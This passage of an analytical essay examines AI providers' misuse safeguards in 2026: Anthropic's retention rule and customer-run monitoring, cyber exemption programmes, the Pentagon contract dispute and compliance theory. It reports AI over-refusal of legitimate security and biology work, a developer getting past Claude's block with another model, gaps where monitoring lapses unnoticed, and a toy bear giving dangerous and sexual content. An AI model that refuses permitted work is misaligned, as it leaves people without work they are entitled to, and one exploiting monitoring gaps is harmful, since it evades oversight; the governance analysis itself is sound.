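Price may also have put customers off. Willison (2026), a weblog on AI, summarises an August *Financial Times* story that Anthropic's best model was struggling to attract users while cheaper tools thrived. Anthropic's annualised revenue still rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. The rule didn't stop the company from growing, though sales of older models could have hidden a loss of customers for Fable.

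Anthropic predicted in the August risk report, which Axios quoted, that the data retention rule would be unpopular and would put its business at risk, "especially if competitors do not follow". It kept the rule because it considered retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and Private Safety Processing

OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, a monitoring system designed to let it keep offering zero data retention. The next day Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, appeared to confirm reports of a similar plan and wrote that Anthropic had been working on it with more than 100 customers, according to The Stack. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September, and Kovacs reported on 24 November that it had entered public beta.

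Suppose that a bank uses Claude Fable 5.2 with all the options in Enterprise Frontier Safeguards turned on. An employee's request then goes through these steps:

1. Real-time classifiers check the request and the answer, as they do for every customer.
2. The text of both goes into the bank's own cloud storage. The bank encrypts it with its own keys, decides who may open it and logs each access. Neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy after the transfer.
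3. An automated monitor reads a rolling window of the stored traffic. It looks for signs of stolen credentials, attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and agents going beyond what their users intended.
4. If the monitor finds a suspicious pattern, it creates an alert called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or answers. The bank's security team collects the case from storage or through an API, and can feed it into the software it uses for other security alerts.
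5. The team can look up the conversations in the bank's own records, and it decides what to do.

On Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company runs the monitor and keeps the data within its own systems. Pogorelec reported that support for Microsoft Foundry was still to come when the beta opened.

Private Safety Processing also leaves the text on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI was developing a second option, in which OpenAI would store the text, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds, so OpenAI's staff could not read it. In both versions, software examines related interactions together, and the customer gets the full alert. The main difference from Anthropic's system is that OpenAI also receives a short signal with the category and severity of the activity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can appeal, explain the activity,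 or choose to show OpenAI the conversations.

| | Anthropic's June rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, all options on | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | Anthropic or the cloud company | The customer, in its cloud account | The customer; OpenAI storage in development |
| Who controls the encryption keys | The company storing the text; eligible customers can add their own | The customer | The customer |
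| Whose staff can read flagged text | Approved reviewers at Anthropic, or AWS staff on Bedrock | The customer's | The customer's; OpenAI's only if the customer shares it |
| What the provider learns from an alert | What the conversation contained, if it runs the review | Undocumented | Category and severity |
| If the customer ignores an alert | The reviewing company can still act | Undocumented | OpenAI can still act |

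"Undocumented" here means that neither Anthropic's announcement nor Pogorelec's report on the beta covers the point.

Both companies also left technical questions open when they introduced these systems. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that software has to decrypt text to scan it, so a promise that employees can't read the text is weaker than a promise that the company's systems can't. It adds that neither company had explained how its software would get access, disclosed its criteria for unsafe activity or published an independent audit. OpenAI promised a technical paper for September.

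A customer that manages its own storage and keys could interrupt the monitoring by accident, perhaps while reorganising its cloud accounts. The two companies don't explain in their announcements whether the model would then stop working or whether anyone would get a warning. If neither happens, a customer could believe for months that it was being monitored when it wasn't.

It is also unclear who decides how long the text is kept. The Stack reported that customers would store it under their own retention policies, while *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reported that the 30-day requirement would remain. A 30-day minimum would have required Fernhill to keep its logs. If customers can choose a week, even a good monitor will miss slow attacks.

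### When the customer does nothing

In Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are each opt-in. A customer that chooses none of the three stays under the June rule, so Anthropic stores the customer's text and approved reviewers can read what the software flags. Because the options take data or review away from the provider, a customer that ignores the programme keeps the provider's protection.

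AWS has a similar default. As of early November, customers eligible for Anthropic's programme had zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until 31 December 2026. After that, AWS planned to keep all their traffic for up to 30 days.

Because the options are separate, a customer could presumably store its own data without choosing fully automated review. Anthropic doesn't say in its announcement who would review the flagged text in that case.

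A customer's neglect is more dangerous after it has opted in to fully automated review. If Fernhill had been under the June rule when its key was stolen, a reviewer at Anthropic might have read the flagged letters and suspended the account. With fully automated review, the Safety Case would go to Fernhill and stay there until someone collected it.

Anthropic might still notice something, because under its ordinary zero-retention agreements it keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy. But no single letter from Fernhill's thief looked wrong, so the classifiers may not have flagged any of them.

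OpenAI's signal could still protect Fernhill's tenants if nobody at Fernhill read the alert, because OpenAI could suspend the account itself. But a category and a severity may not be enough to act on, since a bank testing its own defences could produce the same signal as someone breaking in. If OpenAI acts on the signal alone, it will sometimes cut off a legitimate customer, and if it waits for an explanation, the outcome depends on the customer again. OpenAI doesn't explain in its post how it would choose.

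Automation might reduce customers' work. Anthropic aims to have a system by 1 January 2027 that investigates attacks with little or no human involvement, starting with possible cyberattacks on some of its products. If the company extended this to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers could receive a finished investigation instead of an alert, though someone would still have to cancel any stolen key or let the system do it.

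### Months without stored text

The September announcement also introduced the temporary zero-retention arrangement for eligible customers' internal applications. According to Anthropic, some companies that build products on Claude may extend it to their own business customers on agreed terms. The real-time classifiers still apply, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement.

While it lasts, cross-request monitoring covers none of these customers' traffic. That share is therefore zero in the protection formula, and the quality of detection and review makes no difference. On Bedrock, a customer that joined at the start could go without this monitoring for four months.

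Restricting the arrangement to internal applications reduces the risk, since members of the public can't type into them. But the attacks Anthropic had described in August came through compromised accounts, which this restriction doesn't prevent. Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement in response to misuse, but without stored text it is less likely to notice the misuse that the June rule was meant to catch.

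The answers to the three test questions therefore differ at each stage. Under the June rule, customers using Fable could not turn the monitoring off, make it less sensitive or control what happened after an alert. Fully automated review lets them control what happens after an alert. The temporary arrangement goes further by letting eligible customers do without cross-request monitoring.

### Commercial pressure or a better design?

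*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes the September announcement as Anthropic backing away after pushback from businesses. The dates support this. Anthropic had studied retention since at least March and still considered it essential in mid-August. It predicted that the rule would hurt its business if competitors didn't follow. Less than two weeks after OpenAI declined to follow, Anthropic announced an exception for the customers who had objected. If safety alone had determined the timing, Anthropic could have kept the rule until the replacement was ready.

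On this view, the replacement is also weaker than the rule because it can leave the customer to review alerts, which TD Bank and U.S. Bank neglected to do for years. In that case, commercial pressure would have shifted responsibility for the control from the provider to the customer.

The first argument for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is that a customer can judge an alert more easily than Anthropic can. An Anthropic reviewer who reads a bank's conversation about weaknesses in its network can't easily tell whether the bank's own testers wrote it, but the bank's security team can check the testing schedule or phone the employee. The bank's staff also have clearance to read the surrounding documents. Many large companies already monitor their employees for misconduct.

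The June rule also gave no protection at firms that couldn't accept it. They could keep using older models with zero data retention, so nobody looked for patterns across their requests. If these firms now use Fable with the new system, their requests will be monitored for such patterns for the first time.

A bank that refuses Fable also gives thieves no access to it, which weakens this argument. Suppose ten banks each face ten attempts at misuse that the real-time classifiers don't stop. Under the strict rule, four banks accept Fable with storage and six stay on an older model with no cross-request monitoring. With the same invented rates as before for flagging, review and action (60%, 90% and 80%), monitoring stops 43% of attempts wherever it covers all traffic.

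This comparison counts each successful attempt with Fable as one unit of harm and each with the older model as half a unit. Under the strict rule, the four banks on Fable face 40 attempts, of which about 23 succeed. The other six banks face 60 attempts, all of which succeed and add 30 units, for a total of about 53. If all ten banks move to Fable under the new system and review alerts as well as the provider did, about 57 of the 100 attempts succeed, so the total is slightly higher. If the older model can do 80% as much harm as Fable, the strict rule's total rises to about 71, and the new system results in less harm.

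If the banks review only 20% of the flags and act on half of those, 94 attempts succeed. That is worse than the strict rule, even if the older model is as harmful as Fable. Letting customers do the review therefore reduces harm only if they do it reasonably well and their previous models were already fairly dangerous. The attacks in Anthropic's September report suggest that the older models were dangerous, but nobody has published data on how well customers review their alerts. The example also leaves out the benefits of giving ten banks a better model, which might justify a small increase in misuse.

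Commercial pressure explains the temporary zero-retention arrangement well, which removed a protection before the replacement existed. It explains the new system's design less well, because Anthropic's work with more than 100 customers must have begun before OpenAI's post. A system that customers demanded for commercial reasons can also still detect misuse well. Whether the new system protects anyone probably depends on the customer. A bank with a security team on duty all night may do better than Anthropic's reviewers, while a firm like Fernhill would do worse.

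Anthropic could limit this problem by choosing which customers to admit. According to the programme's application page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, the company confirms each organisation's eligibility and doesn't guarantee access. The second argument becomes much stronger if Anthropic admits only organisations that can show they have staff to handle alerts.

### Figures that would settle the question

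The most useful figures would be the share of Safety Cases that customers open within a day and the share that lead to action, such as cancelling a key. Anthropic could compare these with the same figures for conversations that its own reviewers handle. If customers do about as well, Anthropic has moved the work without weakening the safeguard, but if many cases remain unopened, customers have hollowed it out. Large and small customers would need separate figures, because good results at a few well-staffed banks could hide poor results at a thousand firms like Fernhill.

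Response rates alone could mislead, since a customer might close every case quickly without investigating. With the customer's permission to read the text, independent reviewers could re-examine a sample of closed cases and count how often they reach a different conclusion.

Counting the organisations that refused Fable between June and August but adopted it after September would test the claim that regulated firms couldn't accept the June rule. The claim would be much weaker if there were few of them, or if most said they had waited because of price. For the temporary arrangement, the important figures are the share of Fable traffic that wasn't stored and the number of attacks on customers without storage that were discovered in other ways.

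Anthropic reported that between July and December 2025 it received 52,000 appeals against bans and overturned 1,700 bans, which gives some idea of how often it makes mistakes that users notice. Comparable figures for Safety Cases would be harder to collect, because Anthropic may have no record of a customer reading a case in the customer's own storage. Customers would have to report what they did with each alert, or at least let Anthropic count how many they opened.

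## Exemptions for trusted or powerful customers

Anthropic's temporary zero retention is one kind of exemption, and providers grant others for different reasons. A firm that analyses malware has to show malware to its model, so a classifier that blocks the firm for doing this is nearly always wrong, and an exemption corrects the error. A large buyer might want the same classifier turned off and threaten to take its contract elsewhere. That threat gives the provider a commercial reason to agree, but it isn't evidence that the classifier is wrong about the buyer.

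Exemptions with identical settings can affect other customers differently, depending on why the provider granted them. Exempting a customer with a legitimate need helps the provider keep the rule strict for others, because it doesn't have to choose between blocking defenders and loosening the classifier for everybody. If the provider grants an exemption because the customer has bargaining power, the rule binds mainly those too small to bargain, and others will ask for the same terms once they hear of it. Many requests involve both, since a big bank can have a good reason as well as a big contract. One check is whether the provider would offer the same terms to a small customer with the same need.

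Even a well-founded exemption can hurt customers who don't have it. The expert customers who could complain most effectively about a crude classifier no longer encounter it, so the provider may be slower to fix it.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Exemptions are especially important in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. Anthropic classifies breaking into a network as "high-risk dual use" because companies often hire testers to do it. Only the tester's identity and the owner's permission separate the test from a crime, and a classifier can't verify either from the text.

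Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes how the company checks customers. Since October 2026, the programme has had three tiers, which loosen the cyber safeguards on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models by different amounts.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests and the tools for them | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids |
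| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations, reviewed with the US government |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Security conditions | Multi-factor login, access keys replaced weekly | Also phishing-resistant login, company-controlled devices, network controls, background checks | Also single sign-on, and malware protection on managed devices |
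| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Individual applicants need a passport or other physical photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. An outside company, Persona, processes the identity data for Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. Red Team applicants must also show that they do red-team work. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, and a document such as a redacted test report from the past 12 months.

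A thief would gain more from an exempt account's key than from an ordinary account's, so the security conditions matter as much as the identity checks. From 15 December 2026, even Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys.

The exemption covers only cyber safeguards, and some activities, such as extortion and denial-of-service attacks, remain forbidden at every tier. Companies that use the API directly must assign their access to particular workspaces. If a Red Team customer exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit.

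Approval covers security work on the customer's own systems, and the customer needs separate approval for each service or product it offers clients. Anthropic accepts applications for managed services, in which the customer's staff operate the model and clients receive only finished work. It also accepts applications for some defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output, but not yet for products that let clients write their own prompts. Without these limits, one approved security firm could pass its exemption on to thousands of companies that Anthropic had never checked.

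### OpenAI's equivalent

OpenAI's programme has two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the cybersecurity filters around OpenAI's general models, and Daybreak Red gives access to models trained to refuse less, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). OpenAI checks identities, monitors use, and since September has required individual users to have hardware security keys.

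OpenAI measured how often its models complete advanced requests, such as combining several software flaws into one attack. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them with its filters and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, which removes the filters. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised model in Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Removing the filters made almost no difference because the general model still refused. An exemption from one safeguard can therefore achieve little while another stays in place, though Blue may help much more with the less risky work it is meant for.

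The legal terms in OpenAI's *Solicită acces la Trusted Access for Cyber*, the Romanian page for its application form, require a customer to cover OpenAI's costs if someone uses the customer's approved access in breach of the terms and a third party claims damages. The usual cap on the customer's liability does not apply. This gives customers a financial reason to guard their access, which Fernhill never had for its alert queue.

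In June 2026, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* barred customers from using the programme to serve their own clients. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that by August OpenAI was letting companies such as CrowdStrike and Cisco build the models into security products and services. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* only lets partners offer products with restricted workflows, or services run by their own trained staff. Anthropic has made a similar change, opening applications for some products between October and early December. The two companies may have loosened their rules because they learned that early customers behaved well, or to keep up with each other.

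### Two exemptions at once on Amazon Bedrock

Anthropic's programme normally requires data retention and human review of flagged traffic, which makes sense because a customer with looser classifiers needs closer monitoring. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* form excluded organisations with zero data retention. By July they could join if they set up a separate workspace with storage turned on, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, but the programme wasn't available on Bedrock.

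In October Anthropic opened the programme on Bedrock, but only to organisations exempt from data retention. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* explains that Bedrock did not yet support human review of automated safety flags. AWS has its own process for reviewing some traffic, but it apparently did not meet this need. Human review was required only for customers that stored their text as usual, so those customers couldn't join.

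The customers with looser classifiers on Bedrock were therefore also the ones whose text wasn't stored for review. Both exemptions were sensible, since not storing text protected confidential data and loosening the classifiers allowed defensive work. But each exemption was safer when the customer didn't also have the other.

Suppose that the classifiers stop 50% of attempted misuse and that monitoring stops 39% of the rest, the rate from the earlier example. Together they stop about 70%. Exempting a customer from monitoring lowers this to 50%, and loosening the classifiers so that they stop only 20% lowers it to 51%. Granting both exemptions lowers it to 20%, a drop of almost 50 percentage points, although either one alone lowers it by less than 20.

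In Anthropic's defence, it had verified these organisations, which may well be safer than average customers, and the zero-retention access covered internal use only. Vetting offers less protection against stolen credentials, though the programme's login rules make credentials harder to steal. Anthropic could have kept the programme off Bedrock until human review worked, but then these defenders would have had to use another platform or do without the programme. The restriction was still in place in early December, and Anthropic planned to admit customers of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards later.

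### Legitimate work that safeguards block

In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software developer describes asking Claude for easy ways to make a product more secure. Claude found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, but the safeguards stopped the work. The developer could have applied for an exemption, but objected that this meant waiting several business days, showing a passport or ID card, and giving up any data retention exemption, with no guarantee of approval. The open-weight model GLM 5.3 confirmed the flaw and helped fix it.

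Anthropic tells customers that they don't need the verification programme to patch known issues, so this developer probably shouldn't have needed an exemption. The application process was making up for a classifier's mistake, but the process can make mistakes too. Anthropic said in July that it expected to decline some eligible applicants.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately has its classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin against missing dangerous ones. The company made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and a classifier it added in June flagged harmless coding requests more often. Fable 5.1 produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, according to Anthropic, but its safeguards still triggered more readily than those on Opus 5.

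The best measurements of wrongful blocking come from models that date from 2024, so current rates could be quite different. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defended live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them, if vague answers count as refusals. They refused 34.3% of requests about analysing malware and 43.8% of those about making systems harder to attack. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the most, at 19.5%, and an open-weight Llama model the least, at 6.6%.

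The models refused 21.8% of requests from students who mentioned that they had permission, compared with 11.6% of other requests. The researchers suggest that models may treat such statements as a trick, because attackers also make them. This is a good reason to check identity outside the conversation, since anyone can claim to have permission but few attackers can produce a year-old business and two certified testers.

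An anonymous test published on the website seconds0 in June found that Fable 5 blocked 43 of 120 harmless exam questions, including all 15 on high-school biology. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The test was small, but Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) confirms that the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked. In Anthropic's testing, an August update cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic has since introduced a verification programme for life scientists as well.

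None of these figures measures the share of legitimate security requests that current classifiers block in ordinary use. Tech Jack Solutions reported that Fable 5's classifier intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions in Anthropic's early data, but that figure includes correct blocks and averages security teams with people who never ask about security. Cisco Talos advises security teams to measure their own refusal rates, and pooling those measurements would help estimate the missing share. If classifiers block a large share of legitimate requests, a more accurate classifier would help more people than an exemption programme, because small developers would benefit without applying.

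Exemptions also affect competition. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that the providers now help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. A security firm still waiting for approval could lose clients to an approved rival.

### The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use"

The Pentagon, the US defence department, publicly used its leverage against Anthropic. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from the court's opinion. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept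 such a term, and Anthropic refused. On 3 March he formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department then ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The Pentagon has a serious argument that an elected government should decide which lawful operations its forces carry out, without depending on a supplier that might object halfway through one. But the clause covered every lawful use, so the Pentagon would never have had to show that a particular mission needed an exception. Anthropic could also argue that a supplier may decline to sell its product for certain uses, and that the government can buy from someone else.

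In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

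On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the head of the department "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

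Anthropic kept both prohibitions despite the Pentagon's leverage, but doing so was expensive. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers at Blank Rome suggest government contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Other providers may conclude that refusing a powerful customer isn't worth it. The majority's reasoning could also matter beyond this dispute, because a provider needs some continuing influence over its model to enforce a mandatory safeguard.

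A powerful customer can also get a limited exemption. The government version of OpenAI's cyber programme gives agencies looser safeguards for approved defensive missions but prohibits offensive operations.

### How private tax rulings became a second tax system

A provider can also weaken a rule through many quiet approvals that each look reasonable. Luxembourg's tax office did something similar with advance rulings, letters that confirm how it will tax an arrangement before a company commits to it. These letters help honest companies when the law is unclear.

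In November 2014 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published 548 of these rulings, in what became known as the Luxembourg leaks. The accounting firm PwC had obtained them for more than 340 companies between 2002 and 2010. Luxembourg's headline tax rate on company profits was about 29%, but some of these companies paid less than 1% on the profits they moved into the country, often through loans between their own subsidiaries.

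Each letter applied to one company, but together they amounted to a second tax system for companies that knew to ask and could afford advisers. This system was invisible to competitors and to most of the foreign governments losing tax revenue.

Such tax rulings proved difficult to judge one at a time. The European Commission decided that Luxembourg's rulings for Fiat and Amazon were illegal state aid because they gave the companies a selective advantage. The EU's highest court annulled the Fiat decision in 2022 and rejected the Commission's appeal over Amazon in 2023. Even rulings that survive a legal challenge can be part of a system that few voters would have chosen.

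After the leaks, Luxembourg limited new rulings to five years and began publishing anonymised summaries. It later ended the validity of rulings from before 2015. EU governments have automatically exchanged information about cross-border rulings since 2017.

An AI provider could build up a similar system by exempting banks from data storage, security firms from classifiers and its largest customers from human review. Each exemption might be sensible, but together they could leave the strict rules covering only a minority of the provider's traffic. Nothing published shows that this has happened at Anthropic or OpenAI, but outsiders would struggle to tell if it had.

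### Conditions for a sound exemption

An exemption should have a written purpose that someone can check. A provider can check whether a firm analyses malware, but calling the firm a "valued partner" does not explain why a classifier should be off. A written purpose also makes it easier to offer the same terms to the next applicant with the same need, whatever the size of its contract.

An exemption should be no wider than its purpose requires. Anthropic's programme does this well through user limits, separate workspaces and separate approval for serving clients. The Pentagon's clause would have been too broad, because it would have removed both prohibitions for every lawful mission.

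An expiry date makes both sides reconsider an approval after the staff, the work or the model has changed. Anthropic can withdraw access at any time, but its programme page gives no end date for an approval, so withdrawal depends on someone noticing a problem. The October version of the page also extends the tiers to new models, so an approval could cover abilities that nobody considered when granting it, unless Anthropic reviews it again.

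The provider should also replace the protection it removes with another control against the same harm. Human review can partly make up for a looser classifier, and changing keys often reduces the damage if one is stolen. Before granting another exemption, the provider should check which ones the customer already has, because the new one may rely on a control that the customer no longer has, as the Bedrock example shows.

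Finally, the provider should publish anonymous totals for each safeguard, including the share of traffic that is exempt and the number of customers with more than one exemption. The pages for Anthropic's and OpenAI's cyber programmes give no such totals. Approval rates by customer size would be particularly useful. If a provider approved 90% of large applicants and 30% of small ones for the same tier, small firms might have weaker security, or large ones might have more leverage. A sample of refused applications would help show which.

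## The argument that mandatory safeguards end in minimal compliance

A sceptic could generalise from cases like TD Bank's and argue that mandatory safeguards usually end up as paperwork. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The safeguard costs the customer more than it returns to the customer.
2. The customer controls something that decides how well the safeguard works.
3. The provider cannot see weak use of the safeguard, or will not punish it.
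4. Therefore customers settle at the least that counts as compliance.

The premises all bear on the customer's own costs and benefits, so they fit into one inequality. A customer that cares only about money will weaken a safeguard if:

cost saved > own benefit lost + (chance of detection × penalty)

Suppose a software company would save $200,000 a year by leaving its alert queue unstaffed. The alerts are worth $50,000 a year to the company, because some of them reveal thefts that increase its bill. If the provider finds out, the company loses $1 million in penalties and interrupted business. With a 5% chance of detection, an unstaffed queue costs the company $100,000 on average, which is less than it saves. With a 20% chance, the average cost is $250,000, so the company is better off keeping the staff. The company breaks even at a 15% chance.

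Detection deters companies only if the provider then acts on it. If a provider discovers 30% of unstaffed queues but penalises only a third of the companies responsible, a company that leaves its queue unstaffed has a 10% chance of being penalised, and companies still gain by weakening the safeguard.

The inequality explains why a customer would weaken a safeguard, but not why it would stop at minimal compliance. It stops there because some kinds of weakening are much easier to see than others. Switching off the monitoring altogether might save the company $250,000, but the provider would notice at once and would almost certainly penalize it. Leaving alerts unread saves a little less, and hardly anyone outside the company can see it. A calculating customer therefore weakens the safeguard as far as it can without the provider noticing, which usually means keeping everything that an audit would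 check.

Harm to outsiders doesn't enter the inequality unless somebody makes the company pay for it.

### Equal opportunity on paper

The US Civil Rights Act banned discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, but did not clearly define the term. According to Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, the sociologist Lauren Edelman argued in a 1992 article that this left employers to work out what the law meant and how to measure their compliance. Her earlier study of 52 organisations, *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, linked the civil rights mandates of the 1960s, which had made arbitrary management look illegitimate, to the spread of formal procedures protecting employees.

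Edelman (2016) argues in *Working Law* that many employers' procedures appear to prohibit discrimination but change little in practice, and that courts came to accept them as signs of compliance. Three conditions encourage this: an ambiguous law, no clear measure of results, and intermediaries such as lawyers and consultants who tell organisations what the law requires. AI safeguards can meet at least the first two, since a provider can require an effective response to alerts without measuring how much misuse its customers stop.

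Unlike the inequality, Edelman's explanation doesn't require employers to calculate anything. They copy what respectable organisations do, and the copying helps to set the standard. The minimum for compliance can then fall over time. If most customers take a week to open an alert, a provider may come to regard a week as normal, even though a thief needs only a day.

In many areas, US law reduces or removes an organisation's liability if the organisation can show that it has an "effective" internal compliance programme. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, Krawiec found little evidence that these programmes reduce misconduct, and argued that they may largely be window dressing. Courts and agencies can see that a programme exists but have too little information to judge how well it works.

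A reward of this kind would make it cheaper for the software company to neglect the alerts. If a well-written policy halved the company's penalty to $500,000, the break-even chance of detection would rise from 15% to 30%.

### Consent banners

Researchers can count compliance directly on websites. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, many sites must ask visitors for consent before tracking them. Site owners often buy a ready-made consent pop-up from a supplier and configure it themselves, so the arrangement resembles the one between an AI provider and its customers.

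*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined the consent pop-ups that five suppliers had provided to 680 popular British sites. It checked them against three minimal requirements based on European law: visitors had to give consent explicitly, refusing had to be as easy as accepting, and no optional boxes could be ticked in advance. Only 11.8% of the sites met all three. Half had no "reject all" button, and about a third counted something other than a clear yes, such as continuing to browse, as consent.

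In an experiment with 40 people, the same researchers found that removing the opt-out button from the first page raised the rate of consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Many sites would therefore have lost a good deal of the data they wanted by using an honest pop-up, as the first premise requires, and their owners controlled the design.

Most of these sites fell below the minimum, whereas the argument predicts that they would settle at it. The most likely explanation is that owners didn't expect anyone to punish them. They couldn't have been relying on concealment, since a regulator can see a pop-up by opening the page. This suggests that an AI provider will achieve little by collecting better information about customers' conduct if it never acts on that information.

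The count has limits. The researchers chose the three requirements themselves, and noted that a site could meet them and still break the law. Some owners may also have kept the supplier's design without thinking about it. Other work has found similar results, though. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) describes an inspection of consent notices at 300 news outlets, 297 of which used manipulative designs.

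### Protection that customers leave switched on

If some owners just kept the supplier's design, a supplier could do a lot of good by choosing a better one. Evidence from login security supports this. Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone, so a stolen password isn't enough to get in. When Microsoft first offered it to all its business customers, less than 2% of monthly users had it, according to Miller (2025). By December 2021, only 22% of Microsoft's cloud login customers had strong authentication (Tech Newsday's *Microsoft Urges Organizations To Use MFA*).

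In October 2019, Microsoft began switching on a basic set of protections, including multi-factor authentication, for every new customer, though customers could switch them off. Weinert (2022), in *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World*, reports that these defaults protected more than 30 million organisations by May 2022. Most left them on, and some added stricter controls. These organisations had 80% less account compromise than Microsoft's customers overall.

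Most organisations apparently had no strong view on multi-factor authentication, though someone who looked only at the 2% might have concluded that they didn't want it and would remove it if Microsoft imposed it. The sceptic assumes that customers weigh up each safeguard, but many never look at the setting.

Microsoft's comparison is observational. The protected organisations were newer than average, and older ones may have had more forgotten accounts and outdated software. Organisations that switched the defaults off also dropped out of the protected group, and they may have been riskier to begin with. Weinert, who then worked at Microsoft, doesn't say how many switched them off. But the difference is so large that selection is unlikely to explain all of it. Weinert also reports that more than 99.9% of hacked accounts lacked multi-factor authentication. If about a fifth of all accounts had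 it, an account without it was about 250 times as likely to be hacked.

Multi-factor authentication is an easy case because it protects the customer's own accounts, which weakens the first premise, and because it needs little work from the customer after the first few weeks. An alert queue needs somebody to read it every day, and inertia leaves alerts unread just as it leaves a login check switched on. Microsoft's figures are therefore good evidence about classifiers and filters, which customers can leave alone, but poor evidence about monitoring that customers have to staff.

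### When paper compliance becomes practice

Even if a company creates a compliance job only to satisfy a provider, the person it hires may take the work seriously, ask awkward questions and resist budget cuts. Auditors and new employees may also expect the company to follow its written policies.

A review published after Krawiec's article, *Compliance Management Systems* (2021), looks at studies on organised compliance programmes. It finds that companies with certain kinds of programme commit fewer violations, although the effects are modest and also depend on managers' attitudes. Careful companies may be more likely to adopt such programmes, which would make the programmes look more effective than they are. Even so, the review fits poorly with the claim that internal compliance is mostly for show.

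In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) argue that growing demands for accountability push organisations to follow their own policies. In their view, a more common problem now is a gap between means and ends, in which an organisation follows its policy without achieving the policy's purpose. They expect this gap where it is hard to tell whether an activity works. Organisations then build ever more complicated internal structures, reform them constantly and divert resources from their main work.

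An AI customer could have this problem if it trained all its staff on the provider's usage policy every year, tested them and kept perfect records, while the misuse came from the users of its product. It would spend far more than the minimum, so the sceptic would be wrong about it, but people outside the company would be no safer.

Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews and found that companies under identical pressure let practice drift from policy in different ways and for different reasons. Some managers did so deliberately, particularly where outsiders knew much less than the company about what it was doing. At other companies the gap emerged unintentionally, because managers faced conflicting expectations and disagreed about them. The inequality describes only the deliberate kind. Raising the penalty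 might deter managers who let practice drift on purpose, but it wouldn't resolve a disagreement between a security team that wants to open the logs and a legal department that wants to keep them closed.

### The talking teddy bear

The best-documented AI case involves toys. In November 2025 the American consumer group PIRG published tests of four toys, including Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy that ran on an OpenAI model. Kumma told the adult researchers where to find knives, pills and matches. It also discussed sexual fetishes with them in detail, and AFP reported that some conversations lasted up to an hour. PIRG wrote that toy companies had clearly added some protections for children, but that these "can break down entirely" (quoted in FlowingData, 2025).

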